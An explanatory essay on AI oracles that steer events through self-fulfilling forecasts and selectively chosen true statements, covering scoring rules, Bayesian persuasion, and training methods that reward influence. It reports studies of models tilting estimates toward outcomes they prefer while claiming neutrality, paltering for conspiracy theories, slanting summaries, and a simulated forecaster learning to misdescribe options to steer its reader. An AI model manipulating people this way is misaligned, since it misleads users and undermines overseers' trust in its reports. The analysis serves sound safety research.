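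Researchers already run simple versions of this test on language models. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) studies models that claim to have chosen at random between two groups of people, such as men and women, in tests of social bias. Each model sees the same pair twice, in opposite orders. A model that always takes the first option picks a different group each time, while a model with a firm preference picks the same group both times. Random choices would match half the time, but most of the models picked the same group more often than that.

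Betley and colleagues reversed the consequences instead of the order. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain figure and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. A model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 favored it in about 58 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it in about 90 percent. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold.

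These answers were steering in the sense used here, since the models' estimates changed with the outcomes those estimates would bring about. The experiment shows that a model asked only for an accurate number can let a preference about the consequences affect which plausible number it gives. It does not show a model steering while being fully honest. The number of spots was the same whatever the models estimated, so the models had room to choose only because the question was hard, and the Claude models often insisted that they were ignoring the bet.

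### Selection without a goal

Someone might still object that a system built only to predict has no goals, and so no preference to express. In 2019, AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a parable about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. The parable started a debate about whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies, and whether it would have to be self-aware to do so.

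John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the Predict-O-Matic would not treat itself as special by default. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would have no reason to identify that machine with itself, just as a student of neuroscience has no inside knowledge of their own brain. It also could not use a prediction as an input to itself, because it would not have finished making that prediction.

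Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. A machine that learned enough about itself to need a model of itself could hold the same information twice, once in the parts that make predictions and once in its model of the Predict-O-Matic, but it would be simpler to use the same parts for both. The machine would then in effect recognise itself. John_Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the system's own workings, and compared Hubinger's argument to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own code.

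Neither of them had experiments to settle the matter. Hubinger's argument depends on the machine having enough data about itself, which is more plausible for a modern language model, since it trains on a lot of text about language models. But a model could learn from that text what such systems are like without being able to predict what a particular one will answer.

Demski's replies suggest that self-awareness matters less than it seems. If a machine explicitly searches for self-consistent predictions, it needs some way to select among them, even if only at random. If it does not search, it may still settle on one, or it may keep giving inconsistent answers forever. He imagined a person who often asks the machine to predict their behaviour and tends to do what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions reinforce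 it.

An example shows how this can select an answer without any goal. Suppose a woman asks the machine every morning how likely she is to go running that day, and then runs with the probability it gives. The machine calculates its forecast by taking the number of days she has run so far, adding one, and dividing by the total days so far plus two. Its first forecast is 50 percent. The next is 67 percent if she runs that day and 33 percent if she rests.

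Every forecast is honest, because her chance of running is whatever the machine announces. After a hundred days, one more run or rest moves the forecast by less than a percentage point, so it has nearly settled. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, and the forecast is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The machine doesn't favor running or resting, but chance events in the first few weeks can determine whether she eventually runs nearly every day or hardly ever.

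In this example, the selection is arbitrary. It is less so in Demski's version, because the predictions most likely to last are those that work best as suggestions. Over time, the person drifts towards habits that are easy to predict and follow, although neither the person nor the machine intended this. If the machine predicts this process, it may give the end point immediately.

Lukas Finnveden argued that if a model's predictions affect the data used to judge it, training would favour models that find self-consistent predictions. He agreed that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way. Whether rewarding accuracy makes a model prefer some candidate answers over others therefore depends on how developers train it, as well as on whether it models itself.

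Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that just lands on a self-consistent answer could be safer than one that selects answers for a purpose, though nobody would know in advance which answer it would reach. That seems right. An accidental tie-break can do serious harm once, for example by giving a bleak forecast of a bank's survival, but it is unlikely to push the answers to many different questions towards the same distant goal. Bengio and colleagues similarly think people can recognise intention when a system reliably reaches outcomes that undirected behaviour would almost never reach.

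### How much room there is

Information theory can be used to measure how much an oracle's choices could achieve. A *bit* is the amount of information needed to pick one of two options, and picking one of k options takes log₂ k bits. A question with two candidates gives an oracle one bit of choice, and the founder's question, with three, gives it about 1.6. Bits from independent questions add up, so twenty questions with two candidates each give 20 bits, which corresponds to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of honest answers. An oracle that tossed a fair coin for each question would give any particular combination about once in a million attempts.

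That figure is an upper bound, and the real amount of control is probably much smaller. If only one question in a hundred has two candidates, an oracle must answer about two thousand questions to make twenty such choices. The choices also may not be independent. For example, once a startup has failed, nobody asks how likely it is to succeed in its second year.

The oracle also chooses a probability rather than an outcome. A founder with a 90 percent chance still fails one time in ten, and one with a 10 percent chance succeeds just as often. An oracle choosing between these two answers therefore controls at most

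1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

of what happens to her. Twenty such choices come to about 10.6 bits, which is equivalent to full control over about 1,600 paths instead of a million. The moving marker is a more extreme case. The predictor has a continuous range of honest answers, so log₂ k has no limit, but it controls at most 0.19 bits of each move.

The number of bits an AI controls does not measure how much its answers matter. A single question about war could matter more than a thousand about restaurants. Suppose an AI could honestly predict either a 0 or a 5 percent chance that a coma patient survives. Its choice controls less than 0.03 bits of the outcome, but it determines whether the patient has any chance of surviving.

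The effects of an answer also tend to fade. A forecast may lift a share price this week, but next month's earnings report will affect it too. If half of an answer's effect disappears each month, less than a thousandth remains after ten months. An oracle steering toward a distant goal would have to keep correcting course, as the third predictor does with the marker. But some effects, such as a bankruptcy or a death, don't fade.

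Readers can also consult other sources, so they depend less on any one oracle's choice. As the startup example showed, even a few people who ignore the oracle can leave it with only one honest answer. But this protects readers less if the other sources are AI systems that choose among equally valid answers in the same way. In the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with surveys of American students, the most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers on average, but only 36 percent of people's first answers. Even the models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree with each other. For example, when they did not name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91 percent of the time.

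Questions about trees and condiments are very different from forecasts about startups, and nobody has shown that models agree as closely when several forecasts would each come true. If they do, a founder who consults three AI systems may get the same forecast from all of them. She and her investors would probably take the agreement as independent confirmation and act on the forecast with more confidence than if only one system had given it.

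## Choosing which true statements to make

An AI system that answers in words has more to choose from than one that gives the founder a single number, because it also selects which true things to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. It can therefore steer events even when its answer cannot affect the fact in question, such as whether a defendant committed a crime last year.

A system that can fit five of a hundred relevant facts into an answer has about 75 million sets to choose from. That is 26 bits of choice from one question, more than the 20 bits from twenty questions with two candidate answers each. As before, this is only an upper bound, since most of those sets would leave the reader with much the same opinion. How far the best-chosen set could move a reader who knows that somebody chose it matters more.

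### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone who may neither lie nor hide anything can still change a rational person's decision. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only to be right, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full result.

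Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. In 100 cases, it gives these results:

| | Report incriminates | Report clears |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
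| Chance of guilt, given the report | 30/60 = 50 percent | 0/40 = 0 percent |

The judge therefore convicts 60 of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent. She knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get as many convictions as possible. Her reasoning is sound, because half of the defendants with an incriminating report are guilty. But the investigation doesn't make her right more often. She decides 70 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, which is the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

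Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no way of communicating with a rational judge would get the prosecutor convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30 percent over all cases, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50 percent, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent of cases.

The prosecutor in this example does not know who is guilty and only chooses what to find out. An AI system would be in the same position if it chose which documents to read before forming a belief. Its report of a 50 percent chance would match its belief, and its reports would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have already done the steering when it chose what to read.

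### When readers hold silence against the speaker

Leaving things out can also backfire. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each found that, under certain conditions, a speaker who must tell the truth but may omit parts of it ends up revealing everything.

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene score from 0 to 5, and each restaurant decides whether to display its certificate. Restaurants with a 5 display theirs. Diners then assume that a restaurant without a certificate on display scored 4 or less, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying theirs too. The same reasoning applies to those with a 3, a 2 and a 1, until only restaurants with a 0 have no reason to display their certificates. Diners can then infer that a restaurant with no certificate on display scored 0.

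Kamenica and Gentzkow show that allowing the prosecutor to conceal results makes no difference if the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever she is shown, because she can treat a missing result as unfavourable.

Diners can draw these conclusions because they know that every restaurant has a score and wants to look clean, and that the certificates are genuine. People who consult a far better informed AI system may know nothing comparable. They cannot tell what it has left out, because they do not know what it knows. Even a suspicious reader learns little from an omission, since a system that knows thousands of relevant facts has to omit nearly all of them. The reader may also not know which conclusion, if any, the system favours, and so cannot correct for it. The prosecutor model requires a list of all the possible states of the world. Tadepalli, an economist who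 related the model to persuasive AI in a forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, expected that making such a list would usually be impossible in practice.

If readers do not allow for selection, the 60 percent limit no longer applies. Suppose there are twenty true and independent facts about a defendant. Ten are each twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, and ten are each twice as likely if the defendant is innocent. Together they cancel out, leaving the chance of guilt at 30 percent. A judge who hears only three of the incriminating facts, and takes them for a fair sample, multiplies the odds of 3 to 7 by eight and arrives at 77 percent. If she instead hears only three of the facts that favor innocence, she arrives at 5 percent.

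### Experiments with accurate statements

Readers respond to which true statements they are shown. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. About four fifths of the participants also saw a hundred-word AI summary that emphasised only the benefits or only the harms described in those results.

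People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The two groups therefore differed by about three quarters of a point, although everyone could read the same results. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only once, shortly after people read the page. Some of the material also contained factual errors, so the experiment is a better test of selecting information in general than of selecting only true information.

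A conversation gives an AI system more chances to choose which true statements to make. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91 percent of the theories false. When the instructions allowed the model to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study with 818 people, the instructions required accurate and truthful arguments, and the increase was 4.6 points. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

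Part of the fall came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory dropped by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was 64 percent as large as when it was free to lie.

Under the rule, the fact-checker still rated 5.9 percent of the claims made in favour of the theories as false, down from 22.8 percent. But Costello and colleagues think the model was mostly *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. It could mention suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Most of these theories were false, so the model had little good evidence to select from. It would probably have more on a disputed policy or an uncertain forecast, where there is real evidence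 on both sides.

An AI system can have a large effect without trying to persuade anyone. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Talking with a model that argued against the theory substantially reduced their belief, even when the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them. The effect was much smaller when they told it to persuade people without using evidence or arguments. Most of the influence came from the facts, and in this case it probably made people's beliefs more accurate.

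Models can also slant an answer without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models first wrote a neutral summary for the person deciding, and then one on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular choice, such as a bank promoting a loan. The second summaries still included about 99 percent of the facts on each side.

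The order and wording changed instead. The institution's goal raised the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one by about 11 percentage points on average. All twelve configurations also described the facts in terms more favourable to the institution. For example, calling a maximum cost "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. Most models showed almost no slant in legal scenarios, however. These results describe the summaries, not what readers decided after seeing them.

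*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring the harm to users. It examines an AI assistant in a test marketplace before and after training on people's ratings of its answers. The estimated harm to users from paltering nearly doubled after this training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Paltering and making unverified claims had been about equally harmful before the training, but paltering was more harmful afterwards.

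Summaries from ordinary products look less worrying. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries that the AI features of three web browsers wrote of articles from fifteen news outlets. The summaries were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. Nobody had given these systems a side to promote, so this fits with the finding that models slant their answers when they have a goal.

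### Studies that let the AI say false things

Some of the best-known results on AI persuasion come from experiments that did not require accuracy, so they cannot show how persuasive a truthful system could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved opinion on British policy questions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive setup, which made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and warns that such systems may give people a lot of inaccurate information.

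Even so, both studies suggest that lying is not the main source of the effect. In the second, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the number of claims mattered most. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When researchers limited one version to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and no longer did better than coached debaters. A truthful system with enough relevant facts could probably match much of this persuasive power.

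The AI systems' average effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

### A rule against false impressions

A stricter rule could cover the impression an answer leaves as well as the truth of each sentence. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) considered this in *Truthful AI*, an early proposal of standards for AI systems. They wanted systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not using true statements to mislead people. But they thought this was too vague to enforce, so they proposed a narrower standard against statements that an AI system should have recognised as too likely to be false. This standard does not depend on how listeners react, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent.

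The narrower standard does not restrict which true statements a system makes, and could even encourage it to be selective. If a system gains from persuading people and can no longer lie, it may rely more on telling them only the truths that persuade. Users who learn that it never lies may also trust its selective accounts more than they should.

Evans and colleagues suggested that users could protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether an informed outsider would call the conversation misleading. The judge who heard three incriminating facts would learn from a truthful answer that she had not heard everything. This seems a good remedy for people who think to use it, but a system that knows its users well could save its most misleading answers for users who never ask such questions.

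A rule against false impressions is also hard to interpret, because almost any short answer misleads somebody about something. If a surgeon says that most patients go home within a week, a patient may understand the hospital stay correctly but be far too hopeful about the months of recovery afterwards. Someone has to decide which impressions matter most, and a patient who fears pain may decide differently from one who fears losing a job.

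Some developers have adopted the broader rule anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to mislead people through selective emphasis, in the documents that set out how they want the models to behave (Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec). The rule does not ensure that models follow it. In the tests by Giannouris and colleagues, two OpenAI models had the smallest average slant but still changed their wording to suit the institution.

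Even perfect compliance would not determine which forecast the oracle should give the founder. An answer to the judge can bring her belief closer to the truth because the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever she hears. But the founder's chance of success depends on the forecast. It is 10 percent if the oracle announces 10 and 90 percent if it announces 90, so she would be right to believe either. If she asked whether a day of research would change her mind, the truthful answer would be no in both cases. She might wrongly think that her chance had been fixed all along, but the oracle could correct that whichever forecast it gave.

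The choice of which true statements to include can even determine which forecasts are honest. In the startup example, 80 and 90 percent would no longer be honest answers if the founder's chance were half a percentage point lower after any given forecast. A few true but discouraging remarks about her market could plausibly lower it that much by putting off investors, though nobody has tested this. If an oracle added those remarks to any forecast it gave, its only honest forecast would be close to 10 percent. The founder would then have an accurate view of her chances, so the oracle might not be breaking a rule against false impressions.

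## What training for accuracy selects

An oracle that chooses forecasts or facts for their effects must favour some effects over others. This preference can arise without its developers intending it. Developers usually train a forecasting system by rewarding accuracy, and some futures are easier to forecast accurately than others.

### Marking a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a mark. Under squared error, a forecaster who announces a probability p loses (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody who announces a 70 percent chance of rain loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the true chance is q, the average loss is

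(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. The second is the penalty for facing an uncertain event, which is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster cannot change q, so they minimize their expected loss by announcing p = q. A scoring rule is *proper* if announcing the true belief always gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement does worse. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

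These guarantees hold only if the forecast leaves the event alone. Once people react to it, the true chance becomes g(p), and the forecaster can reduce both parts of the loss. An honest answer makes the first part zero, so its expected loss is

p(1 − p)

Honest answers score better the nearer they are to 0 or 1. Suppose an oracle could honestly tell a struggling firm's creditors either that the firm has a 99 percent chance of collapse or that it has a 60 percent chance of recovery. The expected loss is 0.0099 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second. A system that selects for accuracy alone would ruin the firm by predicting collapse, although nobody rewarded it for ruining firms. As an extreme case, Hudson (2024) mentions in *Joint Scoring Rules* that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

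### The founder's best-scoring forecast

An honest AI could tell the founder in Heitzig's example that her startup has a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success. The expected loss is 0.09 for forecasts of 10 and 90 percent and 0.16 for 80 percent. Training for accuracy therefore rules out 80 percent but gives no reason to choose between 10 and 90 percent, the two forecasts that lead to the most different futures.

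However, announcing either that success is impossible or that it is certain gives the oracle a lower loss than any of these three answers.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 percent | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
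| 100 percent | 95 percent | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Announcing a certainty makes the oracle wrong by five points, which adds very little to its loss, but it also removes nearly half of the loss from uncertainty. So an oracle that minimised its expected loss would tell the founder something it knew to be false.

The two false answers also tie, but only because of the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible suffers an infinite loss if it happens, so the best report avoids both 0 and 100 percent. For the founder, the best report is between 97 and 98 percent, which makes her true chance of success about 94 percent. The best low forecast, about 2 percent, scores slightly worse. Switching from one standard scoring rule to another would therefore settle whether she succeeds, for reasons unrelated to her or her investors.

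Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run and could honestly announce a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Squared error again gives 10 and 90 percent the same expected loss, 0.09. But under their formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, announcing that a run is certain has an expected loss of only 0.054, while no low forecast has one below about 0.078. An AI that minimised its expected loss would therefore announce that a run is certain, and depositors would then empty the bank about 95 times in 100.

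### When the only honest answer loses

The problem remains even when there is only one candidate answer. In the inflation example, where the slope is one half, the only honest answer is the baseline chance of 20 percent, which has an expected loss of 0.16. Announcing that high inflation is impossible lowers the true chance to 10 percent and the expected loss to 0.10.

The best-scoring report does not have to be more extreme than the honest one. In the election example, the honest forecast for the leading candidate is about 78 percent. If the pollster announces 70 percent instead, more supporters worry and turn out, and the candidate's chance of winning rises to about 84 percent. The forecast is off by 14 points, but the expected loss falls from 0.173 to 0.156 because the race is more predictable.

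Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this. For any such rule and any answer strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function makes that answer the only honest one but gives another report a better score. This holds even if the function's slope must be below 1 everywhere. They build a function in which the true chance follows the forecast almost exactly. Nearly every report is then nearly accurate, so the forecaster loses little accuracy by moving to a report that makes the event more predictable.

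They also show that such cases are normal. If somebody draws a smooth reaction function at random from a broad class, the chance that a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is also honest is zero. For squared error, the reason is visible in the condition that any best-scoring report between 0 and 1 must meet:

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½)

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only by coincidence, if the report is exactly one half or people do not react to small changes in the forecast at that point.

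The same condition also limits how wrong the best-scoring report can be. Because p is at most ½ away from ½, the error under squared error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. Under the logarithmic rule, it is at most about 0.22 times that slope. If the steepest slope is ½, the best-scoring report can be wrong by up to 25 percentage points under squared error and about 11 under the logarithmic rule.

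Errors that large do occur. If the baseline chance of high inflation were just under 50 percent, the best report under squared error would be zero, and the true chance would be just under 25 percent. The report would be almost 50 points from the honest answer, which is as far as a second bound in the paper allows at that slope. That bound grows without limit as the slope approaches 1.

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts about events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them, abandoning the rest because the computation took too long. The average distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above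 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from giving every outcome an equal chance, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly the outcomes responded to the forecast. The averages are a poor guide to any actual oracle because real readers don't react like random matrices, but the errors arose without anyone designing the functions to reward dishonesty.

### Scoring rules that shrink the error

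The size of the error depends on the scoring rule, so a developer could look for a better rule. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found a family of strictly proper rules that make the error as small as the developer likes, provided the developer knows a limit on how strongly people react. Under these rules, the penalty for a small mistake grows exponentially with the announced probability, at a rate K, and the error is at most the steepest slope divided by K. A developer who expects a slope of up to one half and wants errors of at most one percentage point needs K = 50.

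This guarantee makes the stakes very uneven. With K = 50, a small mistake near 67 percent lowers the score about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake near 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another, and that an AI system that learned from such a rule might forecast much worse where the stakes are low. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. If the event has three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule offers the guarantee, and some reaction functions produce errors roughly in proportion to how strongly people respond.

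These rules also don't make the oracle indifferent between honest answers. Under the exponential rule, an honest answer scores higher when the probability it gives is higher, so an oracle that maximised its score would tell the founder a number very close to 90 percent. Under the mirror image of the rule, it would tell her a number very close to 10 percent. A developer who picked one version for its mathematical convenience would therefore also be setting her chances.

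Training for accuracy will never favour the middle answer, 80 percent, under either version. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, an honest answer that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them.

### Learning that treats the outcome as fixed

A training method may never find the answer that scores best. Which answer it finds depends largely on what it compares.

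Suppose a developer trains a forecasting system on a long series of startups that all respond to forecasts as the founder's does, and the system starts by announcing a 70 percent chance of success. The developer could nudge the forecast towards each outcome, as if the forecast had no effect on that outcome. Slightly fewer than 70 percent of these startups succeed, so the forecast drifts down, which lowers the success rate further. The forecast stops falling at 10 percent, where it matches the success rate.

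Another way is to have the system try forecasts on either side of 70 percent and keep whichever scores better. Forecasts a little above 70 score better, because they make success more certain. The system therefore keeps raising its forecast until it announces 100 percent. Nearly all the startups then succeed, whereas nearly all fail under the other method, even though both methods use the same startups and scoring rule.

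The mathematical difference is a single term. Under squared error, the first method changes the forecast in proportion to

p − g(p)

which is zero at every honest answer. The second method works with the full effect of a change in the forecast, which is twice that gap plus g′(p)(1 − 2p). The added term is the reward for moving the event itself. At the honest answer of 10 percent the gap is zero, but the added term is about 0.39, so the second method continues down to zero.

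Researchers call an answer *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast of the outcomes it causes, and *performatively optimal* if it has the best score once its effects are counted. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable answers are exactly the honest ones. Training in small steps still moves away from the founder's 80 percent, as trial and correction does. But it can also reach a candidate answer where the slope is steeply negative, and trial and correction may never find such an answer.

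Oesterheld and colleagues sort common training methods by whether they treat the outcome as fixed. In ordinary supervised learning, a system makes a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts towards it. This method treats the outcome as fixed and tends towards honest answers. Many forms of reinforcement learning do neither, because they try different answers and strengthen those that scored higher. A system that learns to estimate the score of every possible answer and then gives the one with the highest estimate also arrives at the performatively optimal answer.

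Competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to change events or leave it in place, depending on the standard of comparison. If a forecaster must do as well as rivals who predict the events that its own forecasts caused, it gains nothing by changing those events. Its average shortfall against the best such rival disappears in the long run only if its average error does, although it may keep switching between candidate answers forever. Prediction markets come close to honest answers when each trader is too small to move the price much. If a forecaster must instead match the score that another forecast would have earned after people reacted to it, only the performatively optimal answer is good enough.

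Like Rubi and Johannes, Oesterheld and colleagues think an oracle could be safer if it has no purpose in choosing among equally valid answers. This is an argument for training that treats outcomes as fixed. The forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes such training as a game in which the forecast is adjusted to match the world, the world reacts to the forecast, and only the honest answers are equilibria.

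### How the incentive gets back in

A developer who uses only supervised learning may still end up with a system that chooses answers for their effects. Hudson lists four ways this could happen:

- The system may search over possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Some other process may select among whole systems according to how well they score.
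- A system that learned only from historical data may behave differently once people read its answers.
- Developers may one day build powerful models by a method that does not use gradients, and so has no built-in habit of treating outcomes as fixed.

Selection among whole systems can happen with ordinary technology. Suppose several companies sell forecasts of consumer demand, and customers drop the ones with poor records. A company whose forecasts happen to make shoppers more predictable will have a better record and keep more customers, even if all the companies train their models the same way and none knows why that one is doing well.

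Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in an early experiment, described in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and experience. They worried that an apparently harmless change to the training method might reveal a hidden incentive without altering what the system was supposed to achieve.

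Their simplest test has a learner predict two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. This adds about 0.25 to the learner's squared error in the current round and removes the other number's whole variance from its error in the next. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

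Ordinary gradient descent passed. It adjusts each prediction using only the error in that prediction, so it doesn't reinforce a prediction for making later rounds easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Many of these learners failed the test, even though each was still minimising the same squared error. A learner that happened to predict a high number got easier rounds afterwards, so it scored better when the learners were compared and was more likely to be copied.

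A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in the current round by betraying the other. The learner played against its own previous move and was supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should always have betrayed. Some learners instead cooperated, giving up current reward to improve the next round. This happened with population-based training and sometimes with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

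Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that had to predict what its users would click. By design, recommendations changed people's interests and could drive some users away. Recommenders with population-based training changed their users earlier, faster and more, even when compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that made one copy easier would move on before it could benefit. This worked in the two simple tests but not well in the recommender.

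In these experiments, the learner gives a worse answer to one question to make later questions easier, whereas the founder's oracle changes the event it is forecasting. Both behaviors come from rewarding accuracy regardless of how the system achieves it. Krueger and colleagues add that a system can still change people by accident when its incentive to change them is hidden. They think this is often better than giving the system an incentive to keep people as they are, because it might then try to stop them from learning anything.

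Later work has looked at influence on the question itself. Hudson ran a simulation in which a model forecast the results of eight possible actions and a simulated reader then chose one, usually one with a favorable forecast. Only the forecast for the chosen action was scored. Hudson deliberately let the training account for the full effect of the forecasts, including their effect on the reader's choice.

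The model became very accurate about the actions that the reader chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. At about that point, the reader's results stopped improving. The model had learned to steer the reader towards actions with predictable results by misdescribing the others. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a forecast was, the more the model gained by ensuring that the reader never tested it. When Hudson continued training a model that had already learned to do this, but without the reward for influencing the choice, the manipulation decreased. A remedy that scores two forecasts against each other reduced it faster and further.

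Hudson's simulation shows what happens when training rewards influence directly. It leaves open how often real training would do so by accident.

### Would careful training be enough?

Training can avoid rewarding influence by using only forecasts that nobody reads until the event is over, since those forecasts can't have affected the event. Gradient descent adds some protection. If a strange answer would help the system only through people's later reactions, it looks like a mistake when the system gives it, so training discourages it. On this view, an oracle would have to learn manipulation from data in which manipulation never helped.

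That is a good argument about what training rewards, but training on such data doesn't penalise the wrong policies either. Rubi and Johannes explain that if no prediction in the data ever affected its outcome, several policies fit the data equally well and differ only once people start reading the answers.

A system trained on thousands of old startups whose founders never saw a forecast might learn to report what it believes will happen, to give the answer with the best expected score, or to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. These three policies give identical forecasts on the old startups, so they get identical scores. When the founder asks about her own company and her investors are listening, reporting beliefs gives 10, 80 or 90 percent. Seeking the best score gives 0 or 100 percent under squared error. Ignoring readers gives 40 percent, her chance if the oracle stays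 silent.

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the honest policy. To find the best-scoring answer, a system must first estimate the probabilities and then work out what to announce. On the training data, the second step never changes the answer, so a system that just announces its estimates does equally well and is simpler, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. This seems a fair reason to doubt that an oracle would learn to tell the founder 0 or 100 percent. The argument is less reassuring about the choice between 10 and 90, because a system that reports its beliefs still needs a tie-break rule and the training data contain no ties.

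The argument from simplicity is also weaker if the system has learned to pursue high scores on other tasks. Developers rarely train a modern language model on forecasting alone, and a model that already pursues high scores elsewhere may need no extra machinery to do so when forecasting.

Historical data also do not distinguish between a system that tries to give the forecast that looks most accurate when it answers and one that tries to give the forecast that turns out most accurate in the end. The two aims lead to different behavior if the system can later affect the result. Suppose an oracle forecasts in March that a bank will fail by December, and in June the bank's managers ask it how to raise money. An oracle with the second aim has a reason to give them bad advice. Rubi and Johannes considered it fairly likely that training would produce a system that treats each question separately,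 but they knew of no way to guarantee or check this.

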